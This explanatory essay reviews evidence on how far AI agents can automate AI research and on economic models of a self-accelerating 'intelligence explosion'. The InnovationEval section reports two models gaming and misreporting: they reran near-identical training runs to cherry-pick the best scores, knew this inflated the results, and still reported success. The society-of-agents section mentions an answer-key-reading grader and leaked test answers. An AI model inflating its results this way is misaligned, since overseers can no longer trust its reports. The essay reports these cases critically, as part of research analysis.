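The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis, allowed for uncertainty in how long people need for each task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a consistent error in the human times could make the horizons wrong by a factor of 2.3. A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that models have almost as much trouble with 2-minute tasks as with 30-minute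 ones, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

More importantly, the tasks may not resemble real research. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes its tasks as self-contained and well specified, with success criteria that a program can check. Requests from colleagues are often vaguer. OpenAI reported in November that its models do worse on tasks its employees assign than on METR's original tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

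Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, tried to measure this gap. At an 80% success rate, horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores were 33 times as long as those OpenAI had measured on its own work, and 41 times as long as Google's. If horizons double every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is about 18 months of progress. But Naam found that the gap was growing, so horizons on real work may not trail the benchmark figures by a fixed time. Employees may also give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress.

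Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 the company's Claude models were writing more than 80% of the code added to its main codebase. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer was adding eight times as much code per day as in 2024. On the most open-ended coding tasks, Claude's success rate had risen by 50 percentage points in six months, to 76%, though Claude also judged which attempts had succeeded.

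Anthropic also gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model, and asks it to make the program run as fast as possible. In May 2025 Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times faster on average, and by April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview was making it about 52 times faster. A skilled researcher would need four to eight hours to make it 4 times faster. Anthropic warns that the gain depends on how much the starting program can be improved. In the NanoGPT speedrun, where people had already spent nearly two years improving the program, the best agent METR tried gained only about 1.5%.

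### Whole projects

Agents have also done well on at least one complete project. In April 2026 Anthropic asked a group of them to find out whether a weak model can reliably supervise the training of a stronger one. The strong model was expected to score somewhere between the weak model's own score and the score it achieves when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed 23% of the gap between those two scores in about a week, while the agents closed 97%.

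The agents proposed and designed every experiment, but people chose the problem and decided how to score it. The agents worked for 800 hours in total, much more than the two people did, and spent about $18,000 on compute. The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

Results have been worse when agents had to invent a general training method. In an early test, *MLRC-Bench* (2025) gave agents seven research competitions, and the best agent closed only 9.3% of the gap between a basic solution and the top human entry. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a more demanding test of newer models, Epoch AI's InnovationEval, which measures whether an agent can match a recent discovery it has never seen.

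The discovery was SDPO, a method in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 each received a strong existing method to improve on and 3,000 GPU-hours (hours of use of a single chip), but no internet access. On a generous reading, Sol achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement, apparently by copying older methods, but its version was much slower to train. When Owen and Bye compared scores after similar training times and excluded gains that broke the rules, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement.

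Both models nevertheless reported success. They had repeated almost identical training runs and kept the best results, although they wrote in their recorded reasoning that this would inflate the scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved copies of the model). If chance gives scores a standard deviation of about one point, the best of ten identical runs will on average be 1.5 points too high. A laboratory that relied on such reports would have to check every claim, losing some of the time the agents had saved.

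The models had trouble implementing the idea as well as coming up with it. GPT-6 Astra, a newer model that had probably seen the SDPO paper in training, got the highest score by partly rebuilding the method, but still scored below the original. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several bad results. Even when Owen and Bye gave Fable 5 the paper, it could not match the published score.

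This test covers only one discovery, and it compares the agents with a human success that somebody chose to publish. Most human teams with 3,000 GPU-hours might also fail to find anything as good as SDPO. The result is therefore stronger evidence that agents can't yet make such discoveries on demand than it is that they are worse than ordinary researchers.

### Choosing between ideas

METR tested judgement more directly, according to Newsroom America. Models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and when METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff judged none of the designs useful. METR rates newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this kind of task, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Judgement may be improving too, but from a much lower level than coding.

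Anthropic found more promising results in records of its researchers' work with Claude. It picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken an unhelpful detour, showed models the work up to that point and asked what they would do next. A separate copy of Claude, which could see how the session had turned out, judged whether the model's next step was better than the researcher's. It preferred the step from the best model of November 2025 51% of the time, and the one from Mythos Preview the following April 64% of the time.

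The researcher had chosen badly at all of these moments. At 127 other moments, where the researcher had chosen well, the models won only about 20% of the time. If Mythos Preview wins 64% of the time when researchers choose badly and 20% when they choose well, it would beat them on most decisions only if they chose badly at least 68% of the time. The improvement from 51% to 64% is still encouraging because Anthropic tested both models on the same moments.

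The tests gave agents very different opportunities to check their ideas:

| Test | Could agents try their ideas first? | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, faster training program | Yes, quickly | 52×, against 4× for a person |
| Anthropic, weak model supervising a strong one | Yes | 97% of the gap, against 23% for two people |
| Owen and Bye, new training method | Yes, but with costly and noisy tests | 15% of the human method's gain |
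| METR, scoring philosophical arguments | No | Worse than people |
| Anthropic, next step in a session | No | Won 64% against bad human choices, about 20% against good ones |

Agents can make up for poor judgement by testing many ideas, if each test takes little compute. Suppose one idea in 20 is good and an agent can't tell which. If it can test 100 ideas, it is almost certain to find a good one, but with only three tests its chance is about 14%. Agents should therefore help most with research that needs only small experiments, and least with research where every trial requires a large training run.

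A model can use error messages to suggest the next step in debugging, but to choose a new research direction it has to predict what will matter months later. Companies also train models by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. This training is much harder to do for research directions whose value takes years to become clear.

### 936 agents and a shared preprint server

If one agent has few good ideas, a laboratory could run hundreds of agents and let them read each other's work. *A Society of AI Scientists*, a preprint led by Rehaan Ahmad and Samuel Schmidgall of the research platform alphaXiv, describes a large attempt at this. Maier (2026) summarizes the results in *A Society of 936 AI Scientists*.

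The study began with one laboratory and grew to 35. Over 12 weeks, 936 agents wrote 936 studies and posted them to a shared server with their code and data. They exchanged about 9,500 messages in chat rooms they had set up themselves. People provided the hardware, budgets and topics but were not supposed to write code or edit papers. Most experiments used open-weight models with at most 14 billion parameters, so they needed little enough compute for other agents to check them.

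The agents were good at correcting mistakes. Of the first laboratory's 62 agents, 20 openly corrected a claim they had announced, often within hours, before publishing the study. One laboratory founded a journal whose agents produced 1,408 reviews for $52.65, or about 4 cents each. When its reviewing system stopped during an outage, the agent acting as editor read the code of three submissions and found a serious flaw in each. In one, the program meant to check answers was looking them up in the answer key. Soon after the editor posted a warning, another agent found leaked test answers in its own study and withdrew it.

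Checking worked much less well when reviewers read only the text. They objected to 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but raised the same objection to 10 of the 16 corrected versions, which disclosed the weakness. When a guest editor turned reviewers' criticisms into programs and ran them on the data, 77 of 156 major criticisms overturned a study's main conclusion. Agents that saw only a paper could not reliably tell whether its claims were true, so sharing code and data mattered a great deal.

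Automated AI researchers also misread their own results. Of 552 summaries of studies that found no significant effect, 68% presented this as proof that there was no effect, even though a small experiment can easily miss a real effect.

The agents produced few new ideas. Ahmad and colleagues compared 125 agent studies of continual learning, which aims to teach a model new things without making it forget old ones, with 166 human papers accepted by leading conferences. About 90% of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method or a benchmark, compared with 20% of the agent studies. Only 11% of the agent studies proposed a solution that beat the strongest existing method, compared with 76% of the human papers.

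This comparison is unfair to the agents because it leaves out the many human papers that reviewers rejected, often for lack of novelty. If the conferences accepted a quarter of submissions and none of the rejected papers contained anything new, only about 22% of all submitted human papers would contain something new, which is close to the agents' figure. The real share is surely higher, because many rejected papers do contain new methods.

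A second comparison used 202 human preprints from the same months, most of which would not have gone through such selection. These papers scored only 0.39 points higher for novelty on a ten-point scale. But the judges were two AI models that read only the text, and the agents' own experience suggests that such judges are unreliable. The agents also gave negative results as much credit as positive ones, which may have encouraged them to diagnose problems instead of solving them.

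The study suggests that many copies of similar models are not equivalent to the same number of different researchers. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude, and agents from the same model family missed the same mistakes, so adding another copy does little to catch them. The duplication parameter λ would therefore be low for this kind of labour, though the study did not estimate it.

Open publishing let agents catch each other's errors, but chains of citations were no deeper than chance would produce, so the agents seldom built long lines of work on one another's findings. In controlled trials, agents that could see the others' scores tended to follow the early leader, much as human programmers with open code did in the TopCoder contest. The main experiment can't show how much sharing helped overall, because it had no equally large group of agents that didn't share their work.

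### More code than progress

Agents can also increase output without increasing progress much. Anthropic says its eightfold increase in code per engineer almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity rather than quality. Some of the extra code does work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026, for example, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one type of error by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to make them. The fixes were useful, but they didn't save Anthropic four years of work, because Anthropic would not have spent that time on them.

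Some of the extra output also has to wait for a person to check it. Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck as its engineers add more code. It now has Claude review every proposed change, and estimates that this would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past failures of its website. In *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026), groups of agents produced notes, drafts and proofs in optimization theory and physical science within weeks, and the two researchers expected a full review to take them months.

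Speeding up one part of a process helps little once the other parts take up most of the time, a limit computer scientists call Amdahl's law. If coding takes half of a researcher's time, making it instantaneous would let the researcher finish at most twice as many projects, assuming each project still needs as much other work as before.

Research may be more flexible than this. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher writing in a personal capacity, estimated how much more research Anthropic's eightfold increase in code represents. If researchers originally spent half their time coding, and code substitutes for other work as in a standard Cobb-Douglas production function, total output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8.

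This result hardly depends on the elasticity of substitution (σ). Total output rises 2.75-fold if σ is 0.5 and 2.91-fold if σ is 2. If σ is 0.5, researchers with faster tools spend less of their time coding and much more on everything else, so they must have become 23 times as fast at coding to produce eight times as much code. If σ is 2, they spend most of their time coding and need to be only 4.8 times as fast.

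The weak point in Kwa's estimate is the assumption that each line of code is as useful as before. In an earlier METR trial, programmers wrote perhaps 1.8 times as much code per task when they could use AI, though the data came from only ten people. Correcting for this, and for agents speeding up unimportant code the most, lowers the estimate to around 2-fold. Kwa also mentions barely useful code, such as a project visualization tool that nobody would have written by hand. His own best guess is about 2.5-fold.

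### How much faster research has become

The simplest way to measure the speedup is to ask researchers. In March 2026, Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with Mythos Preview compared with what they would have produced without any AI, and the median answer was about four times as much. A METR survey of a wider range of engineers and researchers found a speedup of around twofold, according to Kwa.

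People are poor judges of how much AI speeds up their work. In a METR trial in 2025, open-source programmers thought AI had made them about 20% faster when it had made them about 20% slower, so they overestimated their speed by a factor of about 1.5. Correcting for the same error would reduce the Anthropic figure from 4 to 2.7. There is no particular reason to expect the same error now, since agents are far better and their users are more experienced. Researchers can't easily repeat the trial, because many programmers no longer want to work without AI.

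Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat below four. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier survey that Anthropic had used in a risk report and said the answers provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of the small sample and the way Anthropic had framed the questions.

Even an accurate estimate of how much agents raise each researcher's output would overstate the speedup in AI progress, because agents don't give the laboratory more chips. Kwa cites a rough formula in which labour has an exponent of 0.55 and compute 0.45. With compute fixed, 2.5 times as much output per researcher would make research about 1.7 times as fast, and four times as much would make it about 2.1 times as fast. Ho and Whitfill give labour a lower exponent, one-third, which would reduce these speedups to about 1.4 and 1.6 times.

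The other approach is to measure whether models are improving faster. METR staff spent 11 weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about 15 employees. They concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the main estimate, based on an index of benchmark scores, at 1.9 times the earlier pace, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

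Other ways of analyzing the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier models may have been better than their scores suggested, which would make the later improvement look larger than it was. The index also consists mostly of tasks with clear answers, on which agents and their training methods do best.

A faster pace could have causes other than AI. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR is confident faster growth in training compute doesn't explain it. Hiring probably doesn't either, because Anthropic's headcount had been growing roughly threefold a year since 2023, although its research staff may have grown at a different rate. METR tentatively guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. If the pace has risen from 1 to 1.9, that would mean AI alone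 raised it to about 1.7.

Anthropic's estimates of how much AI speeds up its research have risen over the year. In April it described the acceleration as "well short of" a doubling. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), Anthropic said in a public report in August that AI had not yet sped up its research by a factor of two, but a private version put the central estimate just below two. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators.

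Outsiders can't check most of this. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, in order to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers." Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) have already used METR's estimate, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, to bring forward their predictions of when AI will replace human AI researchers.

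## Whether automated researchers would make progress accelerate

Anthropic's research sped up while the company was still hiring people and buying chips, so it remains unclear whether progress would keep speeding up if staff and chips stopped growing and only the AI systems improved. Cunningham and colleagues call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good argued that a machine able to design better machines would "unquestionably" set off an "intelligence explosion". The outcome is less certain in economists' models, because each improvement can also make the next one harder to find.

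### AI copies as research labour

Once AI can do everything a human researcher does, a laboratory can add research labour by running more copies of its model. Whitfill and Wu write total research labour as:

L = H + A × C/c

H is the number of people, C is the inference compute set aside for research, and c is the compute one copy needs when efficiency A equals 1. Suppose a laboratory has 1,000 researchers and enough chips to run 10,000 copies, so L is 11,000. If better algorithms halve the compute each copy needs, the same chips can run 20,000 copies and L rises to 21,000. The same discovery would not increase the number of researchers in a laboratory staffed only by humans.

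(A now measures the efficiency of running models as well as training them. The equation assumes that the two improve together, which they may not.)

When copies far outnumber people, L grows in proportion to A. Suppose for the moment that research needs only labour, so that research effort R does too. Putting A in place of R in Jones's equation gives:

dA/dt ∝ A<sup>λ</sup> × A<sup>1−β</sup> = A<sup>1+λ−β</sup>

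Dividing by A gives the growth rate:

growth rate of A ∝ A<sup>λ−β</sup>

The growth rate rises as A rises if λ is greater than β, that is, if r = λ/β is above 1. Each doubling of research effort then more than doubles efficiency, so more than twice as many copies can look for the next improvement. If r is below 1, progress slows down even though machines do all the research.

Under the same equation, each doubling of efficiency takes 2<sup>β−λ</sup> times as long as the one before, which determines how quickly progress would speed up or slow down. Suppose λ is 1 and the first doubling takes six months. The next two doublings take 4.2 and 3 months if r is 2, 5.3 and 4.8 months if r is 1.2, and 7.1 and 8.5 months if r is 0.8.

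Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains that in the conventional model, historical growth rates are enough to tell whether this loop explodes. They determine r but not λ, and a low λ would make the acceleration much more gradual. If λ were 0.39, the estimate from computer chess, an r of 1.2 would shorten the second doubling only from 6 months to 5.7, and a sudden thousandfold increase in research labour would make discoveries only about 15 times as fast.

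### When copies need experiments

If research also needs experiments, and the laboratory's experimental compute is fixed, the condition depends on the elasticity of substitution σ. Whitfill and Wu derive a different condition for each case, with γ as the weight of compute in research:

| Labour and experimental compute | Condition for self-sustaining acceleration | In terms of r |
|---|---|---|
| Substitutes (σ above 1) | λ > β | r above 1 |
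| Cobb-Douglas (σ equal to 1) | (1 − γ)λ > β | r above 1/(1 − γ) |
| Complements (σ below 1) | β < 0 | No positive r is enough |

In the Cobb-Douglas case, with labour's share at one-third as in Ho and Whitfill's calculation, r must be above 3 for progress to accelerate. The central estimates in the studies described earlier are only about 0.8 to 1.9.

The condition for complements is much harder to meet. The laboratory's fixed supply of experiments caps research effort, however many copies it runs. Progress can then keep speeding up only if β is negative, meaning that ideas get easier to find as methods improve. In that case, a fixed team of people would already produce ever faster growth without AI. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, and it would differ greatly from what economists have found in crops, chips and medicine.

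A laboratory can fail this condition and still speed up perhaps 30-fold, by Tom Davidson's estimate for a σ of 0.83. The table shows only what happens eventually, as the number of copies grows without limit, and not how much progress would take place before then.

### How strong the feedback is now

These conditions assume that AI can already replace researchers. Cunningham and colleagues instead ask how much research gains from each improvement in today's models. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines a model's scores on many tests. Their condition multiplies three quantities around the loop:

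r × (gain in research effort per index point) × (index points per unit of efficiency) > 1

They set r to 1 because they assume that efficiency and research effort both triple each year. They set the last quantity to 6.5, the slope of the index against the natural logarithm of training compute, so doubling effective compute adds about 4.5 points. Each additional point therefore has to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15%. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching to the newer model raised its research productivity by more than this.

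The estimate of the actual gain starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, when studies had not clearly shown that AI made engineers faster. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's staff have since reported a fourfold gain in output from using Claude. Spreading that gain evenly over the 16 points gives ln(4)/16, or about 9% per point.

At 9% per point, doubling algorithmic efficiency would raise research effort by about 48%. Research effort would have to rise by 100% for the next doubling to take the same time. The same 16 points would have had to make research almost 12 times as productive to reach that threshold.

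Several of these inputs are guesses:

- The threefold growth in research effort assumes that AI labour is still a small part of the research budget. No laboratory publishes how much it spends on running models for research.
- The slope of 6.5 comes from training compute, and applies to algorithms only if they help equally at every scale, which the evidence on Transformers contradicts.
- The fourfold gain is the staff's own estimate. They were also describing Mythos Preview, while the 16 points are for Opus 4.8.

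Changing one of them can reverse the result. If efficiency grew tenfold a year, as Anson Ho guesses, r would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the 9%. But the survey concerns people's output, and people are only one input to research. With a labour share of one-third, a fourfold gain in output per person would raise research effort by only about 3% per point.

Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback is probably getting stronger. They say the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 added far more to research productivity than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. They also cite OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of its research compute used for running coding models had grown 100-fold in six months. The company is unlikely to have made that change if the models were of little use.

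The 9% figure is an average over more than a year, so the recent figure could be higher. If the first eight of the 16 points added nothing to research productivity and the last eight produced the whole fourfold gain, the recent figure would be about 17% per point, which is above the threshold.

### More tasks and cheaper copies

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* splits the feedback into two parts. In Karthik Tadepalli's model of interdependent research tasks, better AI can take on a larger share of the tasks (capability) or do more work per chip on those it can already do (efficiency). Progress accelerates indefinitely only if both improve fast enough.

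If efficiency alone improves, the tasks still left to people limit overall progress. Tadepalli uses a value of 0.61 for substitution between tasks. At that value, automating half of the tasks would raise research capacity at most about sixfold, even with unlimited AI labour, and automating 90% would raise it at most about 370-fold. But if a laboratory of 1,000 people had only enough chips for AI to do the work of another 2,000, its research capacity could at most triple, because automating more tasks would spread the same AI labour more thinly.

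The efficiency condition is that r, which is efficiency growth divided by staff growth, must be above 1. Tadepalli's estimate of 1.07 (0.92 divided by 0.86) barely meets it.

For the capability condition he uses METR's time horizons, which doubled every 131 days from 2023 in the data he used, a continuously compounded rate of 1.93 a year. He attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more training compute. He then needs to know how much research work consists of long tasks. From the time people took on METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon automates about 60% of the work that only people could do before. The calculation is:

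(1.31 × 0.46 × 1.93) / ((1 − 0.61) × 0.86) ≈ 3.5

Here 1.31 measures how quickly long tasks become rare. With unrounded inputs, the result is 3.45, so doubling research effort would raise the ceiling set by human-only tasks about 11-fold (3.45 doublings). This estimate is uncertain because the 1.31 comes from only 15 tasks that took people more than four hours. METR's tasks are also tidier than real research, so AI with longer horizons may automate less of that research than in the model.

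Tadepalli allowed for uncertainty by drawing random values for all six inputs 200,000 times. Both conditions held in 49% of the draws, only the capability condition in 37%, only the efficiency condition in 7%, and neither in 7%.

The 49% should not be read as the probability of an intelligence explosion, because Tadepalli chose the ranges to cover published estimates, and nobody knows how often the truth falls in each part of them. When a central estimate is very close to the threshold, about half the draws will land on each side, however uninformative the data are. The simulation also doesn't account for factors missing from the model, such as experimental compute. The efficiency returns would be 0.8 if research effort had grown at 1.15 a year, the rate Ho and Whitfill get by counting OpenAI's compute as well as its staff.

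The largest unknown is how fast efficiency is improving. Learning that rate exactly would remove 45% of the variance in whether a draw meets both conditions, compared with 24% for the other five inputs together. Progress accelerates indefinitely in none of the draws in the slowest fifth for efficiency growth, and in 85% of those in the fastest fifth. The evidence for this rate also varies widely. Tadepalli's estimate from the cost of running models would give returns of 1.36 by itself, while the part of training progress that doesn't depend on scale would give 0.1.

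The two studies cover different stages of automation. Cunningham and colleagues, who find the feedback too weak, estimate its strength over the past two years, when people still did much of the research. Tadepalli, who finds it about strong enough, asks what would happen eventually, after AI had taken over nearly all the tasks. Both could be right if the feedback gets stronger as automation spreads.

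### Feedback through chips and the wider economy

The discussion so far assumes a fixed number of chips. But better AI earns money that companies can spend on more chips, and it may also help engineers design better ones. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) model research in several sectors that make each other more productive. They find that growth becomes explosive when the combined feedback through technology and the economy is strong enough to overcome diminishing returns.

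In one simulation with software research fully automated and research in other sectors only 5% automated, simulated growth becomes infinite within six years. According to the same study, bottlenecks don't change this result if tasks are automated fast enough.

With these extra loops, the software loop doesn't have to be strong enough alone. In the calculation by Cunningham and colleagues, 9% per point gives the software loop a strength of about 0.56, where 1 is the threshold. If the same approach is extended to the economy, the other loops need to add only the remaining 0.44. This would be a broader kind of acceleration, because chips would no longer be fixed.

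Forethought's *Once AI research is automated will AI progress accelerate* gives rough odds of about 50% that the software loop could sustain acceleration without help from the other loops, 65% for chip technology and 80% for chip production. The loops with the best odds are probably also the slowest, because a company can install a better algorithm in days but needs years to build a chip factory.

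The economic loop has also been hard to measure. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine out of ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. AI companies have kept buying chips anyway, largely with investors' money, and can continue as long as investors expect large profits. Local opposition is another obstacle. It stopped at least 20 American data-centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

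### What the equations leave out

In these models, if acceleration never stops, efficiency reaches infinity on a particular date. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, traces this result to the assumption that feedback is continuous. A real laboratory has to design, train and test a new model before that model can help with the next one. Ord calls the time this takes the generation time. He proves that, however much each generation improves, progress can't become infinite by a fixed date unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

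He illustrates this with a scenario that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1985. AI researchers double the speed of computers in two years, then use the faster computers to double it again in one year, then in six months, and so on. After four years they have made infinitely many doublings. But suppose no doubling can take less than three months, perhaps because engineers have to manufacture the chips. The researchers then make four doublings in the first three years and nine months, and four more every year after that. Computers would still become 16 times faster each year, but the pace would no longer rise.

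Ord considers it quite plausible that AI progress would accelerate as automation shortens each generation, then continue at a high but steady percentage rate, and eventually level off as methods approach some limit. A minimum generation time doesn't rule out further acceleration, since each generation could bring a larger percentage gain than the last. But because of that minimum, a few years of rising growth rates would not be evidence that progress was heading for infinity.

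The models may also underestimate progress. Most treat A as efficiency, so research produces more copies of the same quality, and Ord says "labour explosion" would be a more precise name for the result. An AI system could also work on making its successor more intelligent, which might be more useful than extra copies. Tadepalli's model similarly counts AI becoming better than any person at choosing research directions only as a gain in efficiency.

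Even a correct forecast could mean less than it seems to, depending on how it measures progress. Suppose a system goes 100 tasks between errors, then 1,000, then 10,000, and finally makes no errors. The number of tasks between errors has gone to infinity, while the system's accuracy has risen from 99% to 100%. Ord points out that METR's time horizon is somewhat like the number of tasks between errors. An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on that kind of task, but the system might still be poor at learning from few examples or having original ideas.

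Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) note in *From AGI to ASI* that obstacles in finite natural systems usually slow this kind of growth long before it approaches infinity. They add that nobody knows when those obstacles would take effect in automated AI research.

### A forecast for 2027 and the case against it

The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, expects automated researchers to take effect late. In the November 2026 update by Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, all the authors think AI that can replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. Previously, even the author with the earliest forecast gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. The authors also give a 35–65% chance that AI will outperform top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

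Other forecasters have been more cautious. In METR's August 2025 survey, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster (a forecaster with an excellent record) gave 8%. The survey predates much of the recent progress, including the doubling of pace at Anthropic that is the AI Futures Project's main evidence.

AI wouldn't need a self-sustaining acceleration to replace researchers in 2027, because companies are still adding people and chips. Progress after that would depend more on how much each improvement in AI sped up the next. Davidson and Houlden estimate that full automation would at first make software progress 2 to 32 times faster, with a median of 8. With computing power fixed, they give about a 60% chance that it would fit more than three years of AI progress into one year, and about a 20% chance that it would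 fit in more than ten. They attribute half of past progress to software, so fitting three years of progress into one through software alone would require software to improve six times as fast. Their median estimate of an eightfold speedup would be enough even if progress never sped up again. The size of the first jump may therefore matter more than whether r is slightly above or below 1. They admit that their numbers depend heavily on guesswork.

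Sceptics argue first that the jump would be much smaller because automated researchers would run out of computing power for experiments. New algorithms may also need larger training runs before they become useful. Cunningham and colleagues describe an extreme case in which an algorithm helps only up to the scale of the available training run, so a tenfold better one adds nothing until the laboratory has more chips. But they suggest that past researchers may have found methods suited to large runs because their employers kept buying chips. Automated researchers with a fixed supply of chips would have good reason to look for methods that work in small runs, as many academics already do, though nobody knows how many such methods exist.

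The second objection is that much of the apparent improvement in algorithms has really been better data, which AI may not be able to keep supplying. The reply is that AI systems can help write problems and build the simulated environments in which models practise, though this would help less with skills that lack checkable answers, such as choosing research directions.

Agents also seem to run out of ideas quickly when they optimize a single program. In METR's tests on the NanoGPT speedrun, agents found the first improvements cheaply, but spending more than a few thousand dollars on a run gained almost nothing. Returns on people's work fell much more slowly. Running more copies of the same agent would therefore be a poor substitute for hiring people, at least on this task.

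Amdahl's law applies to training too. If agents could improve only one step of training, progress would speed up for a while and then stall.

But these limits may apply only to a particular model. Cunningham and a colleague compare AI research to picking apples, where each model quickly picks all the fruit it can reach and the next model reaches higher. If so, newer models would find improvements that older ones missed. An advance in one narrow area could also help in others, for instance by letting models learn from fewer examples. Laboratories could test this by giving successive models the same program and budget. If each new model stopped at about the same point as the last, the sceptics' case would be much stronger.
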